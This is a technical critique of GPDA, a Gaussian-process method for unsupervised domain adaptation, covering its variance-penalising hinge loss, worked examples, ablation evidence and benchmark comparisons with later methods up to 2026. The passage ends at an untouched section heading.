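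Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, prove a result of this kind for adversarial adaptation in general. Gradient descent is guaranteed to converge to a local equilibrium only if the learning rate stays below a bound. Their theorem covers simultaneous updates, so it applies more directly to a one-step variant in Saito and colleagues' supplement than to the three alternating steps. The alternating version is also sensitive to the number of times G updates on each batch. In adaptation from SVHN's house numbers to MNIST's handwritten digits, the standard deviation of accuracy over five runs was 2.6 percentage points with two updates and 0.4 with four.

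Changing the optimiser can also make the adversarial game easier to train. Acuna and colleagues replaced gradient descent with Runge–Kutta methods, which follow the players' curved paths more accurately, and gained up to 3.5% in less than half the training iterations. So the game is hard to optimise, but that alone is not a reason to use a Gaussian process.

Two classifiers may also be too few. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Classifiers for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, ran the adversarial algorithm with two to ten classifiers on a pair of digit tasks, and two was not the best number. But the number of pairs to compare grows quadratically with the number of classifiers, and each classifier adds many weights. In the network for SVHN and MNIST, the two classifiers already account for 12.6 million of the 38.1 million weights. One can instead draw any number of classifiers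 from a probability distribution over them.

### The unlucky draw

GPDA gets its distribution over classifiers by fitting a Gaussian-process classifier to the source labels. Each class j has a latent function fⱼ, which computes a score from the features z = G(x). For any target image, the posterior gives each class's score a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ, and each classifier drawn from the posterior predicts the class with the highest score.

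Kim and colleagues want nearly all draws to pick the same class. Let t be the class with the highest mean. They ask that t should still win when its own score comes out α standard deviations too low and a rival's comes out α standard deviations too high:

μₜ − ασₜ ≥ μⱼ + ασⱼ for every other class j

With α = 1.96, each of these two events has a probability of 2.5%. The condition is stricter than that figure suggests, because a rival class usually overtakes the top class only if its score is well above its mean and the top class's score is well below its own in the same draw. If the two standard deviations are equal, a rival that just meets the condition overtakes the top class in fewer than 0.3% of draws.

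For training, Kim and colleagues use a simpler condition. Let r be the class with the second-highest mean and σ_max the largest standard deviation of any class. The top class must lead by at least 1 + ασ_max, and the loss is the amount by which it falls short:

loss = max(0, μᵣ − μₜ + 1 + ασ_max)

This is a hinge loss, which is zero once the lead is large enough and rises linearly as the lead shrinks. It penalises only the largest standard deviation (the square root of the predictive variance) across the classes, which may belong to a class that has no chance of being predicted.

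The paper calls the simpler condition slightly stricter than the original, but this is guaranteed only when ασₜ is at most 1. For example, if every standard deviation is 1 and α is 2, the original condition requires a lead of 4, while the simpler one requires a lead of 3.

### One photograph, worked through

Suppose a target photograph gets mean scores of 2.0 for car, 1.2 for truck and 0.1 for plane, the largest standard deviation is 0.3, and α is 2. The lead is 0.8 and the required lead is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, so

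loss = 1.2 − 2.0 + 1 + 0.6 = 0.8

Without the variance term, the required lead would be 1 and the loss 0.2. The variance therefore accounts for three quarters of the loss on this photograph, although the classifiers rarely disagree about its label. If all three standard deviations are 0.3, truck scores higher than car in about 3% of draws, and two draws give different labels about 6% of the time.

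The calculation doesn't use the true label, so the loss is 0.8 whether the photograph shows a car or a truck. Suppose training then raises the mean for car to 2.4 and lowers the mean for truck to 0.8, with everything else unchanged. The table compares GPDA's loss with the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class and can be computed only with the label. The probabilities are calculated from the mean scores.

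| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPDA's loss on the photograph | 0.8 | 0 |
| Log loss if it shows a car | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Log loss if it shows a truck | 1.27 | 1.86 |

GPDA's loss reaches zero whether the classifier has become more confident in a correct answer or in a mistake.

The loss also makes a wrong label hard to correct. To relabel the photograph as a truck, training would first have to make the two means equal, which would raise the loss to 1.6, twice its starting value, before the loss could fall again. Gradient descent with small steps on this photograph alone only lowers the loss, so it never reaches that point. The correction has to come from the source labels or other target images, which can change the photograph's scores because all images pass through the same feature network. GPDA therefore depends a good deal on how many target images the source-trained classifier labels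 correctly at the start.

### Where the variance comes from

To get μ and σ cheaply, Kim and colleagues use the inner-product kernel, under which each latent function is a weighted sum of learned features, fⱼ = wⱼᵀφ(z). The features φ come from a further neural network that all the classes share. Each weight has a standard Gaussian prior. GPDA approximates the posterior for each class's weights with a Gaussian that has mean mⱼ and a diagonal covariance matrix Sⱼ, with one variance sⱼᵢ for each weight. The score's mean and variance are then

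μⱼ = mⱼᵀφ(z)

σⱼ² = Σᵢ sⱼᵢ φᵢ(z)²

If the photograph above had just two features, with values 1 and 2, and the weights for car had means of 0.4 and 0.8, the mean score would be 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.0. If the weights' variances were 0.01 and 0.02, the variance of the score would be 0.01 × 1 + 0.02 × 4 = 0.09, and its standard deviation would be 0.3.

The diagonal matrix leaves out correlations between weights, which can hide the uncertainty that domain shift creates. If two features always occur together in the source images, the labels determine the sum of their weights but leave each weight uncertain, so a target image with only one of the features should get a high variance. This can be checked exactly in a regression version where each weight has a prior variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 1, and both features equal 1 in each of 99 source examples. For a new input that has only the first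 feature, the exact posterior variance is 0.50, but the best diagonal approximation, by the criterion used in GPDA's training, gives 0.01.

Training fits the means and variances by maximising the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO = Σᵢ E_q[log P(yᵢ | W, φ(zᵢ))] − Σⱼ KL(q(wⱼ) ‖ N(0, I))

W is the set of all the weights, q is the approximate posterior, and i runs over the source examples. The ELBO is the negative of the variational free energy in Bayes by Backprop, so it increases with fit to the source labels and decreases as q diverges from the prior. It equals the log marginal likelihood minus the divergence of q from the true posterior, so changing q to raise the ELBO brings q closer to that posterior. The expectation in the first sum has no closed form, so the algorithm estimates it by drawing 50 sets of weights. Each set equals the mean plus the standard deviation times Gaussian noise,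 so it depends smoothly on mⱼ and Sⱼ, and gradient descent can adjust both.

### The two alternating optimisations

GPDA alternates between fitting the posterior and reshaping the features.

| Optimisation | Quantity minimised | What may change | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | −ELBO | Means mⱼ and variances Sⱼ of the weights | Labelled source images |
| Model selection | −ELBO + λ × average hinge loss | Feature network G and kernel features φ | Labelled source images and unlabelled target images |

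The paper offers λ = 10 as an example and uses λ = 50 and α = 2 in its experiments.

The target images never directly change the means and variances of the weights. If the hinge loss could change Sⱼ, it could shrink these variances, which would then no longer describe the uncertainty that remains given the source labels. Under this restriction, the variance on a target image can fall only because the image's features change, or because the posterior changes when it is refitted to the source data.

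Lu and colleagues made the opposite choice in their own method, STAR, which also puts a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance over the classifier's weights but keeps the adversarial steps. It therefore trains the variances partly to increase disagreement on the target images. STAR uses the variance to find misplaced target features, not to measure the uncertainty that remains after learning from the source labels. The paper attributes STAR's success to large variances that mark misaligned features, but its histograms support this only weakly, since the fitted values started near 0.127 and still lay between roughly 0.116 and 0.128 after 300 epochs.

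GPDA avoids the conflict in the adversarial algorithm, where one step maximises what another minimises. Its two optimisations still have different objectives. Variational inference leaves out the hinge loss and may raise it again after model selection has lowered it, so the combined objective is not guaranteed to fall from one round to the next. I expect this problem to be much milder than the adversarial conflict, because both optimisations share the ELBO.

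The printed formulas also weight the two domains very unequally. They scale the source log-likelihood to a sum over the whole training set, but average the hinge loss over target images. For *VisDA*, with its 152,397 source renderings, they multiply the average source log loss by 152,397 and the average target hinge loss by 50. If an implementation followed these formulas, the target images would have much influence only once the network fit the source labels almost perfectly.

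### What gradient descent can do to lower the loss

During model selection, the weights' means and variances stay fixed, and gradient descent can change only the features. It can lower the hinge loss by making the features of target images more like those of source images. If no source image activates a feature, that feature's weight has no effect on the source likelihood, so minimising the divergence from the prior gives the weight the prior's mean of 0 and variance of 1. If the photograph in the worked example activates this feature at 0.5, the mean scores stay the same, but the variance of each score rises by 0.25. The largest standard deviation rises from 0.3 to 0.58, and the loss rises from 0.8 to 1.37. Switching the feature off for that photograph removes the extra loss.

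Jean, Xie and Ermon (2018) used the same effect for regression before GPDA, in *Semi-supervised Deep Kernel Learning*. Their method adds the average posterior variance on unlabelled inputs to the usual training loss of a deep kernel. They explain that variance serves as a proxy for distance in feature space, so the network learns features that place unlabelled examples near labelled ones. The penalty would have no effect with a fixed kernel, because the distances could not change. They also show that the procedure amounts to Bayesian inference with an explicit extra penalty on the posterior. This penalty adds an assumption, because it favours features that make the unlabelled inputs look similar to the labelled ones even when they are not.

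In Gaussian-process regression, the variance does not depend on the observed values, so moving an unlabelled input towards an example reduces the variance just as much whether that example has the right or the wrong value. GPDA's hinge loss is a little more selective, because it also falls as the gap between the highest-scoring class and the others widens. This second way to lower the loss moves the photograph's features away from the boundary between car and truck.

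The third way is to reduce the variance by relying on features whose weights the source labels determine precisely. In the two-feature example, the second feature contributes 0.08 of the total variance of 0.09. Reducing its value from 2 to 1 would cut the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.17, but it would also lower the mean score for car from 2.0 to 1.2. Whether this change is worthwhile depends on how it affects the score for truck.

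Undesirably, the loss can also fall to zero because the features grow larger. Multiplying all the photograph's features by five gives means of 10, 6 and 0.5, with a largest standard deviation of 1.5. The loss is now 6 − 10 + 1 + 3 = 0, yet truck still scores higher than car in about 3% of draws, because car's lead and the standard deviations have grown by the same factor. The original condition for an unlucky draw still fails, with 10 − 3 = 7 for car against 6 + 3 = 9 for truck. A hinge loss of zero therefore does not prove that the classifiers agree, and the objective does not directly limit the size of target features.

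GPDA's published objective has no term to control the proportions of the classes. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore give every photograph in *VisDA* the features of a rendered bus. The photographs would then all have low variance and a wide lead for the predicted class, and the classifier would still label the renderings correctly. Saito and colleagues were concerned about a milder form of this, so in their *VisDA* experiment they added a loss that encourages an even spread of target images over the classes. Without it, the alignment could become unbalanced. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a more general danger, that adversarial alignment can reduce the discrepancy between domains while increasing λ, the error of the best single classifier for both.

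GPDA can also reduce its predictive variance to zero on a set of photographs without lowering the minimum error that Dong and colleagues derive for any learner.

### Max-margin learning on the original images

Kim and colleagues first present GPDA as a search for a feature space that both domains share. The network G maps images into this space, and the network φ computes the kernel's features from G's output. But the objective uses the two networks only in the combination φ(G(x)), so they can be merged into one network. GPDA is then a Gaussian-process classifier on the original images, trained on labelled source images and required to keep a wide margin on unlabelled target images. In this sense, the paper calls GPDA equivalent to max-margin semi-supervised learning.

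The equivalence is exact as a description of the algorithm. Unlike methods that match domains, this one has no term that compares the source and target feature distributions. Any movement of target features towards source features is a by-product of the margin and the variance. If α is zero, the target loss is an ordinary hinge loss with the classifier's own top class in place of the missing label, and the Gaussian process contributes only through the way it fits the source data.

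When α is above zero, GPDA requires a larger margin for images with higher posterior variance. An image with no variance would need a margin of only 1. The photograph in the worked example needs 1.6, or 2.17 with the unfamiliar feature switched on.

GPDA requires a minimum margin between the top two class scores even when an image's predictive variance is zero. Unlike a pure variance penalty, it therefore also acts on a photograph too blurred to tell a car from a truck. If every classifier gives the two classes the same top score, the hinge loss is 1, and training will push the classifiers to favour one of them.

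## Does penalising predictive variance raise accuracy on the target data?

GPDA scored higher than the adversarial method in every comparison that Kim and colleagues published. It is harder to tell whether the variance term caused the improvement, because they tested GPDA without that term only on small images of digits, and GPDA differs from the adversarial method in several other ways.

### Digits and road signs

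Five of the tasks use small images. Four of these use digits from SVHN (house numbers), MNIST (handwritten digits) and USPS (digits scanned from American mail). In the fifth, the classifier learns from computer-drawn traffic signs and must recognise photographs of German signs in 43 classes. Kim and colleagues ran each experiment five times. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent and, where the paper reports it, the standard deviation across runs. The adversarial method is that of Saito and colleagues, with four updates of the feature network per batch.

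| Source and target | No adaptation | Adversarial | GPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN to MNIST | 67.1 | 96.2 ± 0.4 | 98.2 ± 0.1 |
| Drawn signs to photographed signs | 85.1 | 94.4 ± 0.3 | 96.2 ± 0.2 |
| MNIST to USPS, about 2,000 images each | 76.7 | 94.2 ± 0.7 | 96.5 ± 0.2 |
| MNIST to USPS, all images | 79.4 | 96.5 ± 0.3 | 98.1 ± 0.1 |
| USPS to MNIST | 63.4 | 94.1 ± 0.3 | 96.4 ± 0.1 |

GPDA is more accurate by 1.6 to 2.3 points, far more than the variation between runs. On SVHN to MNIST, it cuts the error rate from 3.8% to 1.8%.

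The size of GPDA's lead is less certain than the fact that it leads. Kim and colleagues took their competitors' results from the original papers rather than retraining those methods. The adversarial method also improved on all five tasks each time the number of updates rose, from two to three to four, and nobody tried five. On USPS to MNIST, going from three updates to four raised its accuracy by 2.3 points, which equals GPDA's lead on that task.

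### Twelve kinds of photograph

For *VisDA*, Kim and colleagues used ResNet-101, a 101-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. Without adaptation, it classified 52.4% of the photographs correctly, averaged over the twelve classes. The adversarial method reached 71.9% and GPDA 73.3%. The paper gives neither the number of runs nor a standard deviation for this experiment, so readers cannot tell how much of the 1.4-point lead is due to chance.

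GPDA's twelve per-class accuracies average 74.1%, not the printed 73.31%, so at least one of its numbers must be wrong. The printed averages for the adversarial method and for no adaptation do match their per-class accuracies. GPDA's lead over the adversarial method is either 1.4 or 2.1 points, depending on which average is right.

| Class | No adaptation | Adversarial, three updates | Adversarial, four updates | GPDA |
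|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 55.1 | 90.3 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
| Bicycle | 53.3 | 49.3 | 60.9 | 74.3 |
| Bus | 61.9 | 82.1 | 83.7 | 80.4 |
| Car | 59.1 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 66.0 |
| Horse | 80.6 | 91.8 | 88.9 | 87.6 |
| Knife | 17.9 | 69.4 | 79.6 | 75.3 |
| Motorcycle | 79.7 | 83.8 | 84.7 | 83.8 |
| Person | 31.2 | 72.8 | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Plant | 81.0 | 79.8 | 88.6 | 90.1 |
| Skateboard | 26.5 | 53.3 | 40.3 | 57.3 |
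| Train | 73.5 | 81.5 | 83.0 | 80.2 |
| Truck | 8.5 | 29.7 | 25.8 | 37.9 |

GPDA is more accurate than the four-update adversarial method in five classes and less accurate in seven. Its overall lead comes entirely from bicycles, skateboards and trucks, where it gains 12 to 17 points. On the other nine classes it is behind by 1.9 points on average. Differences this large in a single class can arise without a posterior, since going from three updates to four lowered the adversarial method's accuracy by 13 points on skateboards and raised it by nearly 12 on bicycles.

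In the table, GPDA improved on the unadapted network in all twelve classes, so the collapse that its objective permits, in which every photograph gets the features of one class, did not happen here. Older methods could make results worse. For example, the domain-adversarial network DANN, which trains features so that a second network cannot tell the domains apart, lowered accuracy on plants from 81.0% to 51.9%.

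### The credit for the VisDA result

Kim and colleagues write that GPDA's advantage on *VisDA* is "mainly attributed to modeling the classifier as a random function", which lets the variance enter the loss. The *VisDA* experiment cannot support this, because it compares whole systems. These are the differences between them:

| | Adversarial method | GPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser on *VisDA* | Stochastic gradient descent, learning rate 0.001 | Adam, learning rate 0.0002 |
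| Batch normalisation | As in the original networks | Added to each layer |
| Classifier | Two ordinary classifiers | One approximate posterior, with a prior on its weights |
| Loss on target images | Discrepancy, plus a term for even class proportions | Margin plus variance |

Batch normalisation, the prior on the classifier's weights and the margin term could each raise accuracy by a point or two. Batch normalisation rescales each feature by its mean and spread within a batch. If the software normalises source and target batches separately, that alone gives each feature the same mean and spread in both domains, which is a crude form of adaptation. The prior regularises the classifier. The margin term pushes target images away from the decision boundary, and would do so even without a posterior.

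To see what each part of the method contributes, Kim and colleagues set two parameters to zero in turn, on the digit tasks only. They plot the results but give no numbers in the text. Setting λ = 0 removes the whole target loss, and accuracy "drops considerably". This shows that the target loss matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of the variance from that of the margin. Setting α = 0 removes the variance and keeps the margin, and accuracy is lower than with α above zero. This is the paper's only direct evidence that the variance term helps, and it is not enough to conclude that the term also helps on *VisDA*.

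Even on digits, the α = 0 test does not quite isolate the effect of uncertainty. Raising α from 0 to 2 widens the required margin for every image, and widens it more for images with high variance. Only this extra widening uses the posterior to distinguish between images. For the photograph in the previous section's worked example, a fixed margin of 1.6 gives the same loss of 0.8 without computing any variance. If a fixed margin equal to the average margin at α = 2 did as well on the digits, the gain would come from the width of the margin.

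When α = 0, the source loss still averages over classifiers drawn from the posterior, so Kim and colleagues go too far in describing this setting as treating the classifier as a deterministic function.

A decisive test on *VisDA* would train GPDA several times each with α = 2, with α = 0, and with α = 0 plus a matched fixed margin, keeping the network, optimiser and normalisation the same throughout. The "random function" claim depends on how the first version compares with the last, and nobody seems to have published that comparison.

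### Setting α and λ without target labels

Kim and colleagues write that λ = 50 and α = 2 were "empirically set", but don't explain what "empirically" means. They mark four competing methods that used a few labelled target examples for validation, and state that GPDA's setting is different. But their plots show target accuracy at each value of α and λ, so they had access to the target labels.

For α, the idea of an unlucky draw supplies a sensible default of about 2.

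No such reasoning gives a value for λ, and validation on source labels is misleading. The loss that λ multiplies involves only target images, so raising λ can improve source accuracy only by accident. Source validation will therefore tend to choose a small λ, but on the digits, target accuracy fell as λ decreased.

That leaves two fair ways to choose λ. The first is to choose it on a benchmark whose target labels are available, then keep it fixed on the next benchmark. Kim and colleagues report the same values for all their tasks, so if they chose them on digits, *VisDA* was a fair test of those values. The second is to create a shift within the source domain, for instance by treating renderings from low camera angles as the source and those from high angles as the target. This assumes that the best λ for the artificial shift is also good for the real one.

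*Trust-Aware Joint Feature-Prediction Discrepancy for Robust Domain Adaptation* (2026) is more explicit than earlier work, stating that its settings come from source validation or standard values, without access to target labels.

### The variance penalty by itself

A cleaner test of the idea comes from the regression method of Jean and colleagues, which penalises variance with no margin and no adversary. With n labelled and m unlabelled examples, they minimise

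−(1/n) log p(y) + (a/m) Σⱼ Var[f(xⱼ)]

where the sum runs over the unlabelled inputs and a sets the weight of the penalty. The control is the same deep kernel with the same network and exact Gaussian-process inference, trained without the second term. Any difference between them is due to the penalty.

The experiments used eight public regression datasets, with 50 to 500 labelled examples from each. A thousand examples served as the test set, and the rest were unlabelled. The table shows the percentage by which the penalty reduced the root-mean-square error, averaged over ten random splits. A negative number means the penalty made predictions worse. The task in CTslice is to predict where along the body a CT image lies, and Electric concerns household electricity use.

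| Labelled examples | Median of eight datasets | Datasets made worse | CTslice | Electric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.2 | 3 | −13.9 | 32.4 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 3 | −22.5 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 3.3 | 2 | −12.0 | −2.7 |
| 300 | 5.8 | 1 | 5.6 | −13.9 |
| 400 | −0.7 | 5 | 15.2 | −5.5 |
| 500 | 2.1 | 3 | 5.8 | −8.7 |

Across all six label counts, the penalty helped in 31 of 48 cases and hurt in 17. The paper's main text gives the results for 100 and 300 labels, and an appendix gives the rest. The typical benefit is a few per cent, but the effect is not dependable and can change sign on the same dataset. On CTslice the penalty hurt with up to 200 labels and helped from 300 on, and the pattern was reversed on Electric. Jean and colleagues found a statistically significant difference from the control on every dataset for at least one label count, so the penalty does have an effect.

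Part of the trouble may be the choice of the weight a. Jean and colleagues chose it from 0.1, 1 and 10 using a tenth of the labelled examples, which is ten examples when there are 100 labels. They deliberately kept the validation set to a realistic size, but choosing with ten examples will often give the wrong weight.

The variance penalty had the best median of the six semi-supervised methods compared at 100 and 300 labels, and came third at 50. COREG, in which two nearest-neighbour predictors label examples for each other, did better than the penalty on four datasets at 100 labels. Jean and colleagues found that three of those four datasets suited nearest-neighbour methods in general. Mean teacher works well for classifying images, but its median error at 100 labels was 44% higher than the control's, which shows that a method that works for classification may not work as well for regression.

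A more practical experiment in the same paper predicts the wealth of African villages from satellite images. It covers 3,066 villages in five countries and uses 300 labelled images. Jean and colleagues report that the method beats the earlier state of the art, a ridge regression, by 15.5%. Most of that gain comes from the deep kernel, which beats ridge regression by 13.8% without the variance penalty.

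| Country | Error reduction, deep kernel alone | With the variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 15.7 | 16.4 |
| Nigeria | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Tanzania | 9.2 | 15.5 |
| Uganda | 13.8 | 12.1 |
| Rwanda | 21.3 | 25.4 |

The penalty cuts the error by about 3% in the median country compared with the plain deep kernel, but raises it by about 2% in Uganda. A version that also uses each village's location reaches a median of 17.9%, but no version uses location without the penalty, so the penalty's contribution to that figure is unknown. The weight a mattered little here, and every value from 0.1 to 10 improved on the plain deep kernel.

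None of these experiments involved domain shift. The random splits draw the labelled, unlabelled and test examples of each dataset from the same distribution, and the satellite experiment doesn't train in one country and predict in another. Under a shift, the penalty would have more uncertainty to remove, but it would also have to pull together inputs that differ more, which requires a stronger assumption that they belong together. The existing evidence has a gap because Jean and colleagues isolated the variance term without a shift, and Kim and colleagues, who did test under a shift, isolated it only in a plot of digit accuracy.

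### Rivals and successors

GPDA's tables omit some strong methods of its time. *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation* (2017), a *VisDA* challenge entry published well before GPDA, trains a network to match the predictions of a second network on randomly altered copies of each target image. The second network's weights are a running average of the first's. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) lists self-ensembling at 84.3% on *VisDA*, 11 points above GPDA. The same table lists adversarial dropout regularisation, which creates disagreeing classifiers by switching off random units, at 74.8% and Saito and colleagues' method at 71.9%. On SVHN to MNIST, *Domain Confusion with Self Ensembling for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2018) reported 99.53%, compared with the 98.2% GPDA later reported.

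Self-ensembling relies heavily on altering the images, which GPDA did not do, so the 11-point difference is not a fair comparison of the two principles. It does show that in 2019 a variance penalty was not the most effective known way to use unlabelled photographs.

The closest thing to a replication is STAR, in which Lu and colleagues draw classifiers from a Gaussian. They report that this improves a variety of existing adaptation methods, both for classifying images and for labelling individual pixels. The result supports using many classifiers instead of two, but it is not evidence for the penalty, because STAR also trains its variances to increase disagreement on the target data.

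*Mitigating Uncertainty of Classifier for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) took up the same idea with a different method. It fitted a Bayesian classifier on Office-31, a collection of photographs of office objects, and found that predictive uncertainty on the target remained fairly high even after the features had been adapted. It attributed this to learning the posterior from source labels alone, and used the unlabelled target images to approximate the target posterior better. Seeger's argument implies that this step, like GPDA's, needs an assumption linking inputs to labels.

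*Certainty Volume Prediction for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) models uncertainty with a Gaussian around each image's features rather than a distribution over classifiers. It links this uncertainty to a smoother decision boundary and attributes better generalisation to that smoothness. GPDA could benefit in the same way, because a target loss that requires wide margins should also smooth the boundary near target images. This benefit would not depend on whether the variances were accurate.

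### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

GPDA's 73.3% on *VisDA* is now dated, and the next table compares it with recent results. Office-Home is a benchmark of 65 kinds of household and office object in four styles, from clip art to photographs. The ResNet rows use ResNet-101 for *VisDA* and the smaller ResNet-50 for Office-Home. ViT-B is a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

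| Method | Network | *VisDA* | Office-Home | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPDA | ResNet | 73.3 | – | Kim and colleagues |
| No adaptation | ResNet | 51.5 | 59.4 | Qi and colleagues |
| DANN | ResNet | 79.0 | 65.3 | Qi and colleagues |
| Minimum class confusion | ResNet | 83.3 | 72.2 | Qi and colleagues |
| Training on generated images | ResNet | 88.4 | 76.7 | Qi and colleagues |
| Trust-weighted alignment | ViT-B | 94.3 | 92.2 | *Trust-Aware Joint Feature-Prediction Discrepancy for Robust Domain Adaptation* |

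GPDA's paper lists DANN at 57.4% on *VisDA*, but *VT-DUDA* (Qi, Berardini and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.0% for DANN with the same ResNet-101. The unadapted network scores almost the same in both papers, at 52.4% and 51.5%. DANN was 16 points below GPDA in the 2019 comparison, and its newer score is nearly 6 points above GPDA's published result, most likely because of better training. Since two reports of the same method differ by 21.6 points, a 1.4-point lead over a copied number is very weak evidence.

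In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) took the published code of several adaptation methods, turned off every adaptation loss and trained on source data alone. The results should have been identical, but they varied significantly between codebases. One method had a deeper classifier, another had extra batch normalisation, a third averaged its predictions over ten crops of each test image, and a fourth augmented its source images more strongly.

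Kalluri and colleagues reimplemented the adaptation methods in a single framework and changed only the network. On DomainNet, a collection of images from 345 categories in six styles, they trained on photographs and tested on clip art. An unadapted ResNet-50 reached 44.9% accuracy. The best published adaptation method for ResNet-50 reached 54.5%, and an unadapted Swin transformer of similar size reached 55.5%. Switching to the newer network therefore raised accuracy slightly more than the best adaptation method did. The best method also helped less with the newer network, improving on the unadapted baseline by only 7% with Swin, compared with 20% with ResNet-50.

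In the same study, removing up to three quarters of the unlabelled target images lowered accuracy by about 1%. Current methods evidently gain little from target images beyond a modest sample. The benefit of a penalty on predictive variance, averaged over target images, might well level off in the same way, though nobody has checked.

Pre-training matters even more. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) trained classifiers from random weights on Office-31. Training only on Amazon's product photographs gave 10.1% accuracy on webcam pictures of the same 31 kinds of object. Qi and colleagues report 77.1% for the same task with a pre-trained ResNet-50 and no adaptation.

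Pre-training can even remove the need for source images. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions, can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes. *Prompt-based Distribution Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports that CLIP, with no adaptation and no rendered images, scores 85.0% on *VisDA* with a ResNet-101 and 88.9% with a ViT-B, both well above GPDA. The same paper finds that conventional adaptation of a ResNet-50 still does better than CLIP where the shift is small.

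The best ResNet results now come from training on generated images. Qi and colleagues adapt an image generator to both domains, then give it a labelled source image and the name of its class to produce a new image in the style of the target. They then train an ordinary adaptation method on these images, which keep the source labels. With 1,000 generated images per class, plus others translated directly from source images, accuracy on *VisDA* rose from 83.4% to 88.4%. Part of this gain again comes from outside data, because the generator was pre-trained.

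Adaptation algorithms still matter, however. *Trust-Aware Joint Feature-Prediction Discrepancy for Robust Domain Adaptation* reports 75.5% accuracy on Office-Home for an unadapted ViT-B and 92.2% for its new method. That 17-point gain is hard to reconcile with the shrinking gains in *UDA-Bench*. The two papers use different protocols. *UDA-Bench* held out a tenth of the target images for testing, whereas the newer method adapts on all the unlabelled target images. The newer paper also takes some of its baseline results from earlier papers.

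DomainNet leaves the most room for improvement. The trust-weighted method averages 52.3% accuracy there, just ahead of the previous best of 52.0%. Its accuracy is 76.1% when the target is photographs and 13.0% when the target is quick line drawings.

Neither of the 2026 comparisons includes GPDA, STAR or any other method that penalises predictive variance. The trust-weighted method uses predictive entropy only to weight each image. In that paper's tables, the method most similar to a variance penalty is plain entropy minimisation, which raises the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on Office-Home from 59.4% to 65.8%. Other methods with the same network exceed 72%. No recent Gaussian-process method appears to have matched the leading methods with the same network, pre-training and data. A variance penalty might still improve the accuracy of a modern pre-trained network, but the published evidence for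 it comes from experiments from 2018 and 2019.

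## Does the gain come from local interpolation or from distributed representations?

Kim and colleagues offer another explanation of GPDA's results on digits and road signs, one that does not mention variance. Gaussian processes generalise by interpolating between neighbouring examples, so they adjust quickly wherever there are training data. Deep networks generalise to unfamiliar inputs through distributed representations, which describe each input with many features, each shared by many inputs. GPDA has both advantages, and Kim and colleagues attribute its better accuracy partly to the combination.

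Distributed representations alone cannot explain GPDA's lead, because the adversarial method, its main competitor, also has them. So does an unadapted network, which did far worse than either. GPDA's training might produce better features than adversarial training does, but the gain would then come from the training objective. Only GPDA has a Gaussian process, so the local-interpolation explanation depends on whether that process interpolates between neighbours.

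### Where the contrast comes from

Kim and colleagues take the contrast from *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), a review of how networks learn features. The review calls a learner local if its prediction at an input depends mostly on training examples near that input. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees and kernel methods with a fixed squared-exponential kernel are all local. These methods rely only on the function being smooth, so they need examples wherever it rises or falls. Bengio had argued since 2005, with various co-authors, that local learning is hopeless for problems like vision, because the number of rises and falls can grow exponentially with the number of interacting factors behind the data.

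With N parameters, a local learner can distinguish roughly N regions of the input space, while a distributed representation can distinguish up to about 2ᴺ because it reuses each parameter for inputs that are far apart.

In their review, Bengio and colleagues therefore treat local interpolation as a weakness, whereas Kim and colleagues list it as a strength. But Bengio and colleagues also recommend combining kernel methods with learned features by putting the kernel on top of the features, which they point out amounts to learning the kernel.

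### Ten optional extras

Suppose a car comes with ten optional extras, such as a sun-roof, and we want to predict its price. A learner that treats each combination of extras separately needs a price for all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. If every extra adds a fixed amount, 11 prices are enough, one for the bare car and one for the car with each extra on its own. The price of the fully equipped car is then the bare price plus the amounts the ten extras add.

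The more local a Gaussian process's kernel is, the less the same 11 prices reduce its variance for the fully equipped car. Suppose each car is described by ten numbers, 1 for each extra it has and 0 for each it lacks, and the prices contain no noise. With a squared-exponential kernel and a length scale of 1, the variance for the fully equipped car is still 99.9% of its value before any prices were known. A length scale of 3 reduces it to 28%, so locality is a matter of degree. A linear model reduces it to zero.

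The linear model's shortcut is valid only if the effects combine simply. Bengio and colleagues list this among the assumptions behind good representations, and note that anyone who adds a linear predictor to learned features is making it. If each pair of extras has its own discount, the model must learn 45 more numbers, 56 in all. If it includes interactions of every order, the total returns to 1,024.

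In the worst case, the quantity might be 1 when the number of extras is odd and 0 when it is even. The bare car gives 0 and each single extra gives 1, so the linear model predicts 10 for the car with all ten extras. The correct value is 0, but the model's predictive variance there is zero, which wrongly indicates certainty. The local kernel's prediction would also be useless, but its high variance would show that.

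The exponential count also shows only how many inputs the features can tell apart, not how the labels of those inputs differ. Ten binary features can distinguish 1,024 combinations, but a linear classifier using them can produce fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to label those combinations in two classes.

Each factor must also vary in the training data, a condition that matters more for domain shift. If none of the cars with known prices has a sun-roof, the other nine extras give no information about what a sun-roof costs. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) uses a similar example, a logistic regression in which one input is constant during training. The data then cannot separate that input's coefficient from the intercept, and the uncertainty appears only when the input changes.

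*VisDA* does not meet this condition. Its renderings vary in angle and lighting, so a network might learn to handle new combinations of shape, angle and lighting. But every source image is a rendering, so the network cannot learn the effect of switching to photographs from the source labels alone, whether it generalises by local interpolation or through distributed representations. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as pre-training on ImageNet or an assumption about the target images.

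### Gaussian processes that are not local

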